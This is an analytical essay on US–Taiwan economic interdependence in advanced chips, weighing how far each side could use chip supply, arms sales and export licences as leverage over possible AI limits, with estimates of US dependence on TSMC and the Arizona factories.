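*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) defines a country's dependence on a relationship by how much the country would lose if the relationship were broken or changed. This is different from merely being affected by events abroad. *Power and Interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 1977) calls the first condition vulnerability and the second sensitivity. A country is sensitive if a disruption hurts it before it has had time to respond, and its vulnerability is the loss it still suffers after doing what it can to adjust. Baldwin notes that the idea of vulnerability is much older than the term, since the Oxford English Dictionary quotes a seventeenth-century writer on the effects of depending on foreign countries for hemp.

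Medical masks show the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) recounts that in January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China. When Beijing kept masks for its own people during the pandemic, American shops ran out. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, so the country was highly sensitive to the loss but not vulnerable for long. Rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, are much harder to replace, because a typical mining project takes nine years to start producing. Premise 2 is a claim about vulnerability, so it depends on whether advanced chips can be replaced quickly, like masks, or only slowly, like rare earths.

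In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) build this difference into a measure of power between pairs of countries. They compare how much each country relies on imports from the other and give more weight to goods that buyers can't easily get elsewhere. They also find that when relations worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain more of this power. The disputes in which a government might exploit dependence can therefore also change it.

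Hirschman had come to a similar view by 1978. His main second thought in *Beyond asymmetry*, a critical look back at his 1945 book, was that a dominant country has many other interests to look after, while the dependent one concentrates on the relationship and works hard to loosen it. The United States is now trying to loosen its dependence on Taiwan for chips, though it is by far the larger country.

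### Why need alone is not enough

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner used bargaining theory in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) to argue that a country does not gain political influence over its trading partner merely because the partner needs the trade more.

Two countries that trade with each other bargain over how to divide the gains. The one that needs the trade less can hold out for better terms, so its stronger position already earns it more money. To get a political concession as well, it has to accept less money than it could have had. Its partner will agree only if it values the extra money more than what it gives up by making the concession. A deal is therefore possible only if both sides end up better off than they would by bargaining over money alone. That depends on how much each values the concession, and uneven trade neither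 guarantees a deal nor rules one out. Wagner concludes that a large country that already sets its tariffs to extract the most from its trade can't also use that trade for political influence.

The model assumes that each side knows what the other wants and that they make every deal that would benefit them both. The chip trade doesn't fit these assumptions very well, because Nvidia and TSMC, not Washington and Taipei, negotiate the price of making a processor. Both governments may therefore have bargaining power that they haven't already used to get better prices.

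It is harder to avoid the condition that a concession must matter more to the side that wants it than to the side that gives it. The nuclear case probably met this condition. Washington badly wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Taiwan could give up reprocessing while keeping its power reactors. So premise 1 explains only part of Taiwan's compliance. By the same reasoning, Washington could probably get Taiwan to accept a limit on AI that did the island little harm, even though it needs Taiwan's chips. A limit that crippled Taiwan's main industry would have been hard to impose even in 1977.

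One of Wagner's qualifications supports the other side. When people face a shortage of something like oil, their government may value the supply more highly than the market price suggests, especially if it is rationing what is left. The foreign supplier then has more bargaining power than its prices indicate. AI chips could be such a good. A president who believes the country is in a race with China would value a year's supply of processors at much more than American companies would have paid for it.

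### How Taiwan got weapons that Washington did not want to sell

US arms sales to Taiwan in the 1970s are a further problem for premise 1. Henry Kissinger said, "The US does not need Taiwan," and Washington wanted to wind down its arms supplies to Taiwan because they were complicating its new relationship with Beijing. Yet sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980.

*Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) explains the increase as "loyalty coercion." A weaker ally complains that its protector is abandoning or mistreating it. The protector worries about what its other allies will conclude and gives the weaker ally more than it had planned. In December 1972, the year of President Nixon's visit to Beijing, Washington agreed to let Taiwan produce the F-5E fighter jet after a year and a half of requests. In 1976 it approved further sales, including missiles and helicopters, explicitly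 to maintain Taiwan's confidence in the United States.

Some of Spindel's evidence is weaker than it looks. The article treats an October 1975 warning to Kissinger that Europeans doubted American reliability as part of Taiwan's campaign. But the "Vice Premier Teng" who gave it was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, whom Kissinger met in Beijing that month. Some of the extra arms may also have been compensation for the defence treaty that Washington was preparing to end. Still, the State Department wrote in a paper in the following weeks that the United States should not damage its commitments in the eyes of Japan and western Europe. American officials were worried about their reputation, whether or not Taiwan's complaints were the reason.

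So Taiwan was getting weapons that Washington was reluctant to sell in the same years that Chiang Ching-kuo was giving way over plutonium. The imbalance between the two countries was the same in both disputes, so it can't by itself explain the different results. Spindel's theory suggests one explanation, which is that an ally can credibly complain of mistreatment only if it has a good record of cooperation, as Taiwan had after offering its bases for the Vietnam War. Pakistan, which took American arms while courting China, tried the same tactic and largely failed. A government caught working secretly towards a bomb would have had a similarly weak case.

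If Washington singled out Taiwan for limits on AI, Taipei could again present itself as a loyal ally under unfair pressure, and Japan and South Korea might listen. Taipei would find that complaint much harder to make if both countries had already accepted the same limits.

A state can use loyalty coercion even if it has nothing its protector needs. Taiwan's chips could also give it a more material kind of influence, like that described by the political scientist Marina Henke in research that Spindel reviews. Henke found that relatively weak states can dominate negotiations over a military coalition when the coalition can't do without them.

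### Who controls a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look beyond trade between two countries to whole networks, such as those that carry payments or data around the world. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

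To gather information through a network's hub or shut other countries out of it, a state needs physical or legal control over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States and its European allies can use it for both purposes as long as they agree. On the internet, by contrast, the United States can make American companies hand over data, but it lacks the domestic institutions to order them to cut other states off.

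TSMC has much in common with the hubs Farrell and Newman describe, though they did not study chip manufacturing in detail. Taiwan has some authority over the company because its factories are on Taiwanese territory, and the United States has some because the foreign direct product rule covers its products. Fishman counts AI chips as an American chokepoint because Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market, but Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips.

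Fishman's three tests for a true chokepoint help in judging whether Taiwan could use this position against the United States. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and the controlling side must be able to do serious harm while suffering little itself. Chinese rare earths pass all three. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of just one of them, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion.

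Taiwan's chips pass the first two tests and probably fail the third. If Taiwan stopped selling to American companies, it would do enormous damage to the United States, but it would also lose its best customers and anger the only country likely to defend it. Fishman observes that states with a choice "don't weaponize interdependence—they weaponize dependence". Because Taiwan and the United States each have a great deal to lose, chips are a poor weapon for either.

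### Compelling, refusing and staying together

People who write about Taiwan's chips often conflate three things. A government has the power to compel if it can make another government do something it would rather not do. It has immunity if it can refuse a demand because punishing the refusal would do the other side too much harm. Two governments have a shared interest in their relationship if both would lose from its breakdown.

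A country can have some immunity from another's pressure without being able to compel it. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States, which in turn needs Canadian energy and car parts. One economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff on Canada would cost Americans about $700 per household. The Trump administration announced such a tariff but then exempted the vast majority of Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average rate was only 3.1 per cent, according to Fishman. American dependence protected Canada from most of the threatened tariff, but it did not enable Canada to dictate American policy.

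A shared interest in keeping a relationship doesn't settle disputes within it. Two companies that would both go bankrupt if their contract ended can still fight over its terms, and either may give way. Wagner notes that the outcome depends on impatience as well as need, and the side that needs the relationship less may be the more impatient one. Washington and Taipei both want the chip trade to continue, but Washington could still win an argument over whether TSMC should register the AI chips it makes.

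The argument that chips protect Taiwan from American pressure goes from this shared interest to the conclusion that Taiwan is immune. Premise 3 connects the two by explaining why a country would not punish a partner it cannot do without. But the premise applies only to punishments that would hurt the country imposing them more than the partner's compliance would help it.

### Which threats remain credible

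Suppose Washington wants Taiwan to register every AI chip that leaves a packaging line and to share the records. The numbers that follow are invented. On a common scale, the register is worth 10 points to the United States and −4 to Taiwan, mostly because TSMC's customers dislike it.

Washington considers three threats. It could end all trade with Taiwan, including the supply of American chipmaking tools and software. It could delay a package of weapons that Taiwan has ordered. Or it could refuse an export licence for the equipment that TSMC needs for one new production line, leaving the existing lines alone. Taiwan's government estimates how likely Washington is to carry out each threat, then multiplies that probability by the harm the threat would cause if carried out. If the result is more than 4, Taiwan is better off accepting the register.

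| Threat | Harm to Taiwan | Cost to the United States | Chance that Washington carries it out | Expected harm to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trade cutoff | 100 | 80 | 2% | 2 |
| Delayed arms package | 8 | 1 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Refused equipment licence | 12 | 3 | 50% | 6 |

The cutoff would be by far the most harmful, but the United States would lose 80 points to obtain something worth 10. Taiwan's leaders hardly believe the threat, so it puts less pressure on them than either of the smaller ones. Delaying the weapons would do Washington little harm, but Congress might object, and the expected harm to Taiwan falls just short of what it would lose from the register. The licence refusal is harmful and credible enough to work. Adding the arms delay would raise the expected harm to 9.2 points, while the United States would lose only 4.

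Premise 3 therefore rules out only the largest of the three threats. Premise 4 is also too broad. The cutoff would stop the supply of chips, but the arms delay would not affect supply, and refusing the licence would reduce only future production. The refusal would also work partly by denial, Kogan's term for making an activity impossible, since TSMC could not open the new line without the equipment.

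The smaller threats are too weak to secure some demands. Suppose that Washington instead wants a cap on chip production that would gain the United States 50 points and lose Taiwan 30. Even if Taiwan were certain that Washington would delay the weapons and refuse the licence, it would reject the cap, because the two together would do only 20 points of harm. The cutoff would do enough harm, but Washington would lose 80 points by carrying it out, so the threat would still not be credible.

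The result could change if the United States wanted a worldwide cap badly enough to give up chips itself. Taiwan's factories could not run for long without American tools and software, so a cutoff would leave every country with fewer AI chips, which is what the cap is for. If 40 of the 80 points the United States would lose came from chips it was willing to give up anyway, it would in effect lose only 40 points and gain a cap worth 50. The threat of a cutoff could then become believable if Washington stopped wanting as many chips as possible and came to regard unlimited AI training as a serious danger.

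Premise 3 is also only a minimum condition. Once Taiwan has refused a demand, carrying out the threat harms the United States and brings no benefit unless Taiwan then changes its mind or other governments learn to take American threats seriously. The United States can therefore be bluffing even when it could bear the harm of following through. One remedy is for Congress to bind the government in advance, as it did with the nuclear sanctions laws that Miller discusses in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. Congress could attach similar penalties to an agreement on AI.

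A government can also find a way to carry out a threat that does itself less harm than its opponents expect. Before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts assumed that Tehran would not dare to close the Strait of Hormuz, because mining it would also block Iran's own oil exports. Instead, Fishman reports, Iran struck a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, and other countries' tankers stayed away while those carrying Iranian oil sailed through. Washington could likewise look for ways to hurt Taiwan that leave the existing chip factories running, such as the arms delay or a tariff on other goods.

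But even a threat that Washington could carry out without much harm to itself loses force with repeated use. Fishman warns against raising economic pressure step by step, because the target starts to adapt as soon as the first measure takes effect. Other countries also respond by relying less on whatever the United States has used as a weapon. If Washington refused TSMC one licence after another, the company would have a growing reason to look for equipment without American technology, although replacing the most specialised tools would take years.

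Taiwan could also retaliate. If it responded to the refused licence by withholding chips, the United States might lose 60 points instead of 3, far more than the register is worth. But premise 3 applies to Taiwan's threats as well. If withholding chips meant a 70-point loss for Taiwan, Washington would have little reason to believe that Taiwan's leaders would do it to avoid a 4-point loss from the register. Taiwan's more credible replies would also be small, such as slowing TSMC's investment in Arizona.

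## How far the United States depends on Taiwan's chips

The United States' losses from a break with Taiwan would depend on how many of its chips come from the island and how long it would take to get them elsewhere.

### What "90 per cent" covers

Estimates usually put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at about 90 per cent. In a February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Mickle uses that figure for "high-end" chips and treats Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's figure of 97 per cent, given at Davos, as a slight overstatement. The Stimson Center uses 90 per cent for the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. But Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 per cent.

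Bloomberg's figure is for capacity in 2024, meaning what factories could make. It would include production lines that Intel and Samsung use for their own processors or can't fill with orders, which probably explains much of the gap.

Estimates of Taiwan's share also depend on which chips count as advanced. Manufacturers name each process after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process, although the names no longer match any measurement on the chip. In 2022 Taiwan had 69 per cent of production below 10 nanometres, South Korea had 31 per cent and the United States had none, according to Boston Consulting Group figures reported by TrendForce, a market research firm. In its own figures for 2023, in Semiconductor Digest, TrendForce draws the line at 16 nanometres, which gives Taiwan 68 per cent and the United States 12 per cent. On a narrower definition, Taiwan's share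 rises to nearly 80 per cent.

Other figures describe TSMC rather than Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics puts the company's share of the world's foundry revenue at 70 per cent, including income from older chips and from its factories abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could verify AI agreements, write that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and they see no alternative of comparable scale or yield to its advanced packaging for AI chips. Ordinary packaging involves more companies but is still concentrated in the region. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, estimates that firms based in Taiwan and China together have over 70 per cent of the market for outsourced packaging and testing.

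For AI chips, "almost all" is therefore a better description than 62 per cent, because TSMC dominates both the processors and the packaging.

### American products that depend on Taiwan

Nvidia was still using N4, an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, for its AI processors in January 2026, according to heise's *Chip manufacturing*. AMD was preparing to use TSMC's new 2-nanometre process for its server processors and Instinct AI chips. Apple, Qualcomm and even Intel were probably among the largest customers for the 3-nanometre process.

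An AI company that switches from Nvidia to AMD, or designs its own chip, usually remains just as dependent on Taiwan, because TSMC makes those chips too. It makes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for example. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, about the prospects for graphics processors, other AI accelerators and central processors. Wei gave no numbers but replied that "all of them are in TSMC".

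Consumer products also depend on Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Apple could lose more than 90 per cent of its iPhone sales without Taiwan's factories. Revenue from personal computers would fall less, by 30 to 40 per cent, because Intel has more than 70 per cent of the market for their processors. Carmakers get about 18 per cent of their chips from Taiwan, but many of these are older types that other countries can replace more easily.

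TSMC has also made chips for American weapons, including the F-35 fighter. The armed forces need far fewer chips than Apple or Nvidia, so the Pentagon could stockpile them more easily. Military AI is harder to protect by stockpiling because it runs largely on the same processors as commercial AI.

### What a cutoff would cost

Bloomberg Economics modelled a Chinese blockade that stops Taiwan's chip exports for a year. American output falls by 3.2 per cent, or about $1 trillion, and world output by 5.3 per cent. In a war between the United States and China, the American loss rises to 6.6 per cent.

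Bloomberg's economists assumed that a manufacturer missing one essential chip can't finish its product, so output falls in proportion to chip supply. In the blockade scenario, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent, and industries that use older chips, such as carmaking, produce 30 per cent less. The economists then traced the effects on suppliers and added 50 per cent tariffs between the United States and China and a shock to financial markets. They acknowledge that stockpiles could reduce the damage, but warn that the financial shock could be larger than in their model because investors have bet so heavily on AI. TSMC's ten biggest customers are together worth $14 trillion.

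An older estimate is much higher. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade group, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. According to Mickle, whose newspaper reviewed the confidential report, McKinsey estimated that the United States would lose $2.5 trillion, or 11 per cent of output, and China 16 per cent. The trade group's members stood to gain from the factory subsidies that Congress was then considering, and Biden administration officials had encouraged the study. But McKinsey wrote the report privately for those companies, which makes it less suspect than a public appeal for subsidies would be.

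The two studies also disagree about how long chip inventories would last. McKinsey expected many large technology companies to have enough chips for several months, while Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks.

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates on its site Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of output. That is about half of Bloomberg's percentage. Yet the institute expects Taiwan to lose nearly 40 per cent of its output, against 12.5 per cent in Bloomberg's model. Because the estimates differ so much, they are better evidence that a cutoff would be very damaging than of how damaging it would be.

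A dispute between Washington and Taipei over AI would probably do less harm than a blockade. If Taiwan withheld only AI chips, and only from American companies, carmakers and phone makers could carry on. Buyers in other countries might also resell some of their AI chips to American companies. The damage would fall mainly on new data centres and the share prices of AI companies, and none of these estimates measures that damage separately.

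A cutoff also would not disable the chips that American companies already own. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, an AI processor works for years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Without new chips, an American developer could keep running its models and training others, but it would have to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. That would be a serious handicap in a race with China, but not an immediate collapse.

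All these losses would last until the United States found other suppliers. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that moving to a new manufacturing process takes about five years. A customer has to learn the process, make test chips, work with the foundry to prepare capacity and then increase production. Wei has an interest in making the move sound difficult, but the slow progress of TSMC's competitors supports his estimate. Like rare earths, advanced chips would take longer to source elsewhere than medical masks.

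### What the Arizona plants make

TSMC chose a site in Phoenix in 2020 and has since raised its pledged investment there from $12 billion to $265 billion. It announced the latest $100 billion in July 2026, after tariff pressure from the Trump administration. The site will take many years to build.

| Part of the Arizona site | Process | State and schedule in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Operating |
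| Second factory | 3 nm | Built, with machines going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm | Under construction; production due by the end of the decade |
| Three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre | Mostly unspecified | Planned; TSMC was seeking permits for the fourth factory and a packaging plant in January |
| Four or more further plants, including packaging | 2 nm and newer | Announced in July, without a firm schedule |

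TSMC has brought some of these dates forward. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that in January 2026 Wei moved the start of the second factory from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. The third-quarter date comes from the October earnings call, described in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%* (张, 2026). After the machines arrive, approving the production lines and raising output can take up to a year, and possibly longer for the most advanced chips, which involve more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*.

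Estimates of output at TSMC's Arizona site are rough. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the first factory and a target of 50,000 for the second. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts the company's 2025 shipments at 15 million wafers, so the first factory would make between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the total, which includes many older chips.

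Even a small number of wafers can supply many AI chips. The processor in a large AI chip can cover about 800 square millimetres, so around 60 fit on a wafer. If 40 of them work and each finished chip combines two, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, one wafer yields 20 chips. At that rate, 10,000 wafers a month would yield 2.4 million chips a year, and 30,000 would yield 7.2 million, more than a third of all the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

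These figures assume that the factory makes nothing else, but Apple and other companies also want its chips. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that customers had already booked all the capacity of four American factories. But in an emergency, Washington could prioritize AI chips over phone chips. Arizona might then produce enough wafers to supply a large part of the American AI industry.

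Packaging is a tighter constraint. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips on it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan stopped packaging Arizona's chips, Nvidia could be unable to turn many of its processors into usable products. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former White House technology official, warned against rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. Feith expects the country to remain "immensely reliant" on Taiwanese hardware for many years.

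TSMC is short of packaging capacity even in normal times. Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting customers' growth, and welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging method. American chip designers could therefore reduce their dependence on Taiwanese packaging before they find another company to make their processors.

### Taiwan's rule on new processes

Taiwan's government unofficially requires TSMC to introduce its most advanced technology on the island first. Mickle reports that this left American-made chips a generation behind Taiwan's, and that they also cost over 25 per cent more. The lag and the higher price discouraged American companies from ordering them.

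TSMC's factories in Arizona are likely to remain behind those in Taiwan. The company earned 30 per cent of its wafer revenue from 3-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2026, more than a year before Arizona is due to make any. It plans to start volume production of A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, in 2028. By the time Arizona makes 2-nanometre chips in quantity, Taiwan will probably be producing their successors.

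The rule has so far affected AI less than phones. Nvidia built Blackwell on a process that factories in Arizona could already use, because makers of large AI chips often wait until a process is mature. AMD's move to 2 nanometres suggests that this wait is getting shorter. If AI designers come to need the newest process as soon as it is ready, a factory one generation behind will be less useful to them.

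In a dispute, Taiwan could also use the rule to delay the transfer of a new process to Arizona without stopping any shipments. This would hurt Taiwan much less than an embargo. Because the rule is unofficial, the government could tighten or relax it quietly.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel and Samsung can already make chips with processes comparable to TSMC's. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* mentions that Intel makes chips in Arizona with 18A, its most advanced process. The United States therefore has at least one leading-edge factory that no Taiwanese company controls.

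But these first devices were Intel's and Samsung's own processors. A foundry must also make other companies' designs in large numbers and at high yields, and customers have doubted that either company could match TSMC at this. In July 2023 the directors of the CIA and national intelligence gave the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm a classified briefing on the danger to Taiwan. Mickle reports that their companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips. Without customers, Intel and Samsung could not meet the terms of their federal grants, and the government cut the grants by a combined $2.3 billion.

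Part of the problem was that each company could leave the others to pay for a safer chip supply. An American chip designer that paid more for an Intel-made processor would lose sales to competitors that stayed with TSMC, and if Taiwan's factories stopped, those competitors would be in trouble too. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that this is why executives don't act.

Orders began to arrive in 2025. Tesla agreed to have chips made at Samsung's plant in Texas, partly because Elon Musk feared an attack on Taiwan. The federal government took a 10% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in promised subsidies, and Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company. Apple's engineers started evaluating Intel's manufacturing. If Wei's estimate of five years is about right, a customer that began serious work with Intel in 2025 would get large volumes of chips around 2030.

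TSMC's shortage of capacity gives its customers another reason to look for other suppliers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the company has become more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it. Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan a $55 billion foundry, Terafab, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer*. Terafab might become an independent American supplier, but TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that the company was discussing using Terafab's capacity and would insist on running any factory it took part in.

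### Half of chip manufacturing by 2029

President Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50 per cent of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in January 2029. His administration has also used the figure of 40 per cent for two different goals. The Stimson Center describes one as meeting 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories. Mickle describes the other, set by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as having 40 per cent of Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturing in the United States.

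No published forecast has the United States making close to half of the world's chips. SEMI, a global industry association, expects American factories to increase their capacity by 50 per cent by 2030 but still have only 10 per cent of the world total, because other countries are building too. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), written with Boston Consulting Group, forecast 14 per cent by 2032.

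The outlook for advanced chips is better. The trade group expected the American share of advanced logic capacity to rise from nothing in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2032. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* put the American share of advanced foundry capacity at 22 per cent in 2030, while SemiMedia cites a TrendForce estimate of about 28 per cent for that year. TSMC's latest $100 billion could raise these figures, but it has no schedule, so it is hard to count on much of it before 2030.

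The goal of meeting 40 per cent of American demand is more realistic. Customers in North America provided 74 per cent of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2025. If American companies also wanted 74 per cent of the world's advanced capacity, a domestic share of 22 to 28 per cent would meet 30 to 38 per cent of their demand. The administration could come close to its goal around 2030, a year or two late, if American customers got everything the domestic factories made. This estimate is rough because TSMC's revenue includes older chips and many of its American customers sell their products abroad.

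A shortage of trained American workers could delay even this. TSMC's Phoenix factories depend on about 2,000 engineers and other staff from Taiwan, according to a June column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and training enough Americans will take years. Feith is also concerned about factory permits. Water is scarce in Arizona, but TSMC expects to finish a recycling plant there in 2028 that will let it reuse at least 90 per cent of its water. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Taiwanese investment in American factories is unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage.

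### American vulnerability in 2027 and 2030

If chip shipments from Taiwan stopped at the end of 2027, the United States would be only slightly better prepared than it is now. TSMC's first Arizona factory would be running and its second would have just started. TSMC was still seeking a permit for its first packaging plant there in January 2026, so that plant is unlikely to be producing much by the end of 2027. Intel could package some chips, but American AI companies would have to rely mainly on the processors they already owned, so Premise 2 would still be true.

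By 2030 the US AI industry should be considerably less vulnerable to losing Taiwan's chips. With three or more TSMC factories, some domestic packaging and perhaps a few large customers for Intel or Samsung, the United States might make about a third of the advanced chips it needs. If the government gave priority to AI and the armed forces, it could probably keep both supplied, though with older designs than Taiwan would be offering. Makers of phones and other consumer electronics would face most of the shortage. But if domestic packaging falls behind schedule, the AI industry could remain almost as vulnerable as it is today.

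The rest of the world would still rely heavily on Taiwan. EIS's *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025) reports TrendForce's forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall only from 71 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent in 2030. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. A blockade in 2030 would therefore still disrupt the world economy and hurt American companies through their foreign suppliers and customers.

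Washington's threats over AI limits could therefore become more credible over the next few years. A president who pressed Taiwan in 2027 would risk nearly the whole supply of new AI chips, while a successor in 2030 might risk only part of it.

### Taiwanese factories on American soil

How well the Arizona plants protect the United States depends on who interrupts the supply of chips. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would not close the plants, although they could run short of Taiwanese materials. Taiwan's government could not easily stop them, because the machines are in Phoenix, under American law. An American president could probably order TSMC to serve American customers first.

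Taiwan would have more influence over the people and knowledge that the factories need. TSMC could call its engineers home, stop sending improvements from Taiwan or withhold its next manufacturing process. Yields might then fall, and the factories would gradually become outdated. But they could keep making chips for some time, especially if enough American staff had learned the work or Taiwanese engineers chose to stay.

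TSMC's Arizona plants therefore reduce American dependence on Taiwan more than they reduce dependence on TSMC. Only successful competitors such as Intel or Samsung would substantially reduce dependence on TSMC, and relying on Samsung would create some dependence on South Korea.

The new factories also make TSMC more vulnerable to Washington. TSMC can't move a finished chip plant back to Taiwan, and the American government can tax the plant, regulate it or refuse it permits. The more of the $265 billion TSMC spends, the more it could lose if Taiwan withheld chips from the United States.

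## How far Taiwan still depends on the United States

Taiwan relies on American companies for most of its imported weapons, and the American military is the only one that could plausibly rescue it in a war. Its chip industry also depends on American customers, software and machines.

### Weapons ordered but not delivered

At the end of September 2026, Taiwan was waiting for American weapons from 28 sales worth $29.72 billion, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Arms Sales Backlog* (2026), a count by researchers at George Mason University. The total overstates the value of the undelivered weapons, because each sale is counted at its full value until the last item arrives. But it leaves out spare parts, maintenance and training, without which Taiwan could not keep its American fighters flying for long.

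Some of these weapons are years late. Washington approved the sale of 66 F-16V fighters in 2019, but the first two reached the island only in October 2026 and three more in November, as Wu and Lai (2026) report in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence specialist in Taipei, told them that American factories can't make missiles fast enough. The sales approved in December 2025 include types of weapon that American forces have been firing in the war with Iran. In March, officials in Washington still said the war had not delayed any shipments to Taiwan (Zengerle and Martina, 2026, *Iran war is not delaying US weapons shipments to Taiwan, officials say*). By May, officials were checking whether American stockpiles were large enough for the operations in Iran.

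These shortages make arms less useful as leverage. Taiwan has less reason to fear a deliberate delay if the weapons will be late anyway, and less reason to make concessions for weapons that Washington can't deliver soon.

Taiwan is also trying to do more for its own defence. After Trump demanded that it spend more, it promised to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of GDP. In May its parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill after months of argument, although President Lai Ching-te had asked for about $40 billion. Fan reports that David Feith, the former White House official, still thinks Taiwan spends too little for its wealth and the danger it faces, and that Washington sees this as a strategic concern.

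### Trump and the $14 billion package

The Trump administration approved $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest sale ever, and China responded with live-fire drills around the island. The next package, worth $14 billion, includes Patriot missiles, a radar and a command system for the T-Dome, Taiwan's planned air defence network, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Trump had not approved the package by November 19, when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

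Reports differ on the package's progress. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) states that Congress approved it in January. But Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reports that in August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon. Both could be right if congressional leaders cleared the package informally in January, as they usually do before the president gives formal notice. Congress can block a sale after that notice, but it has no comparable way to make a president give notice.

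Earlier in 2026 Trump said that he had discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Xi. The discussion itself worried Taipei, because President Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing before selling it weapons. Trump went further after the Beijing summit in May, telling Fox News that he was holding the arms package "in abeyance", that it "depends on China" and that it was "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). He did not say what he wanted in return, though at the time he wanted China to import more from the United States and to use its influence with Iran.

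His officials described the delay differently. Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the sale was still under review and that "paused" was the wrong word for it, as Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’* (2026) reported. In September he said the United States had to balance such sales against its own needs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026).

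Xi's visit to Washington that month didn't settle the matter. David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, said afterwards that Trump presents the Taiwan sales to Xi as ordinary business and had once asked whether Xi would like to buy some weapons too (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Trump disputed the remark the next day, according to PBS News' *Trump says Perdue 'was probably talking about Taiwan'* (2026). In October Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said he knew of no plan to split the package into smaller sales, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026). Later that month an American official said the chances of a split had "gone way up".

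The missile shortage probably explains much of the old backlog. For the new package, Trump's explanation deserves more weight than Rubio's, because the decision is Trump's and he explicitly tied it to China.

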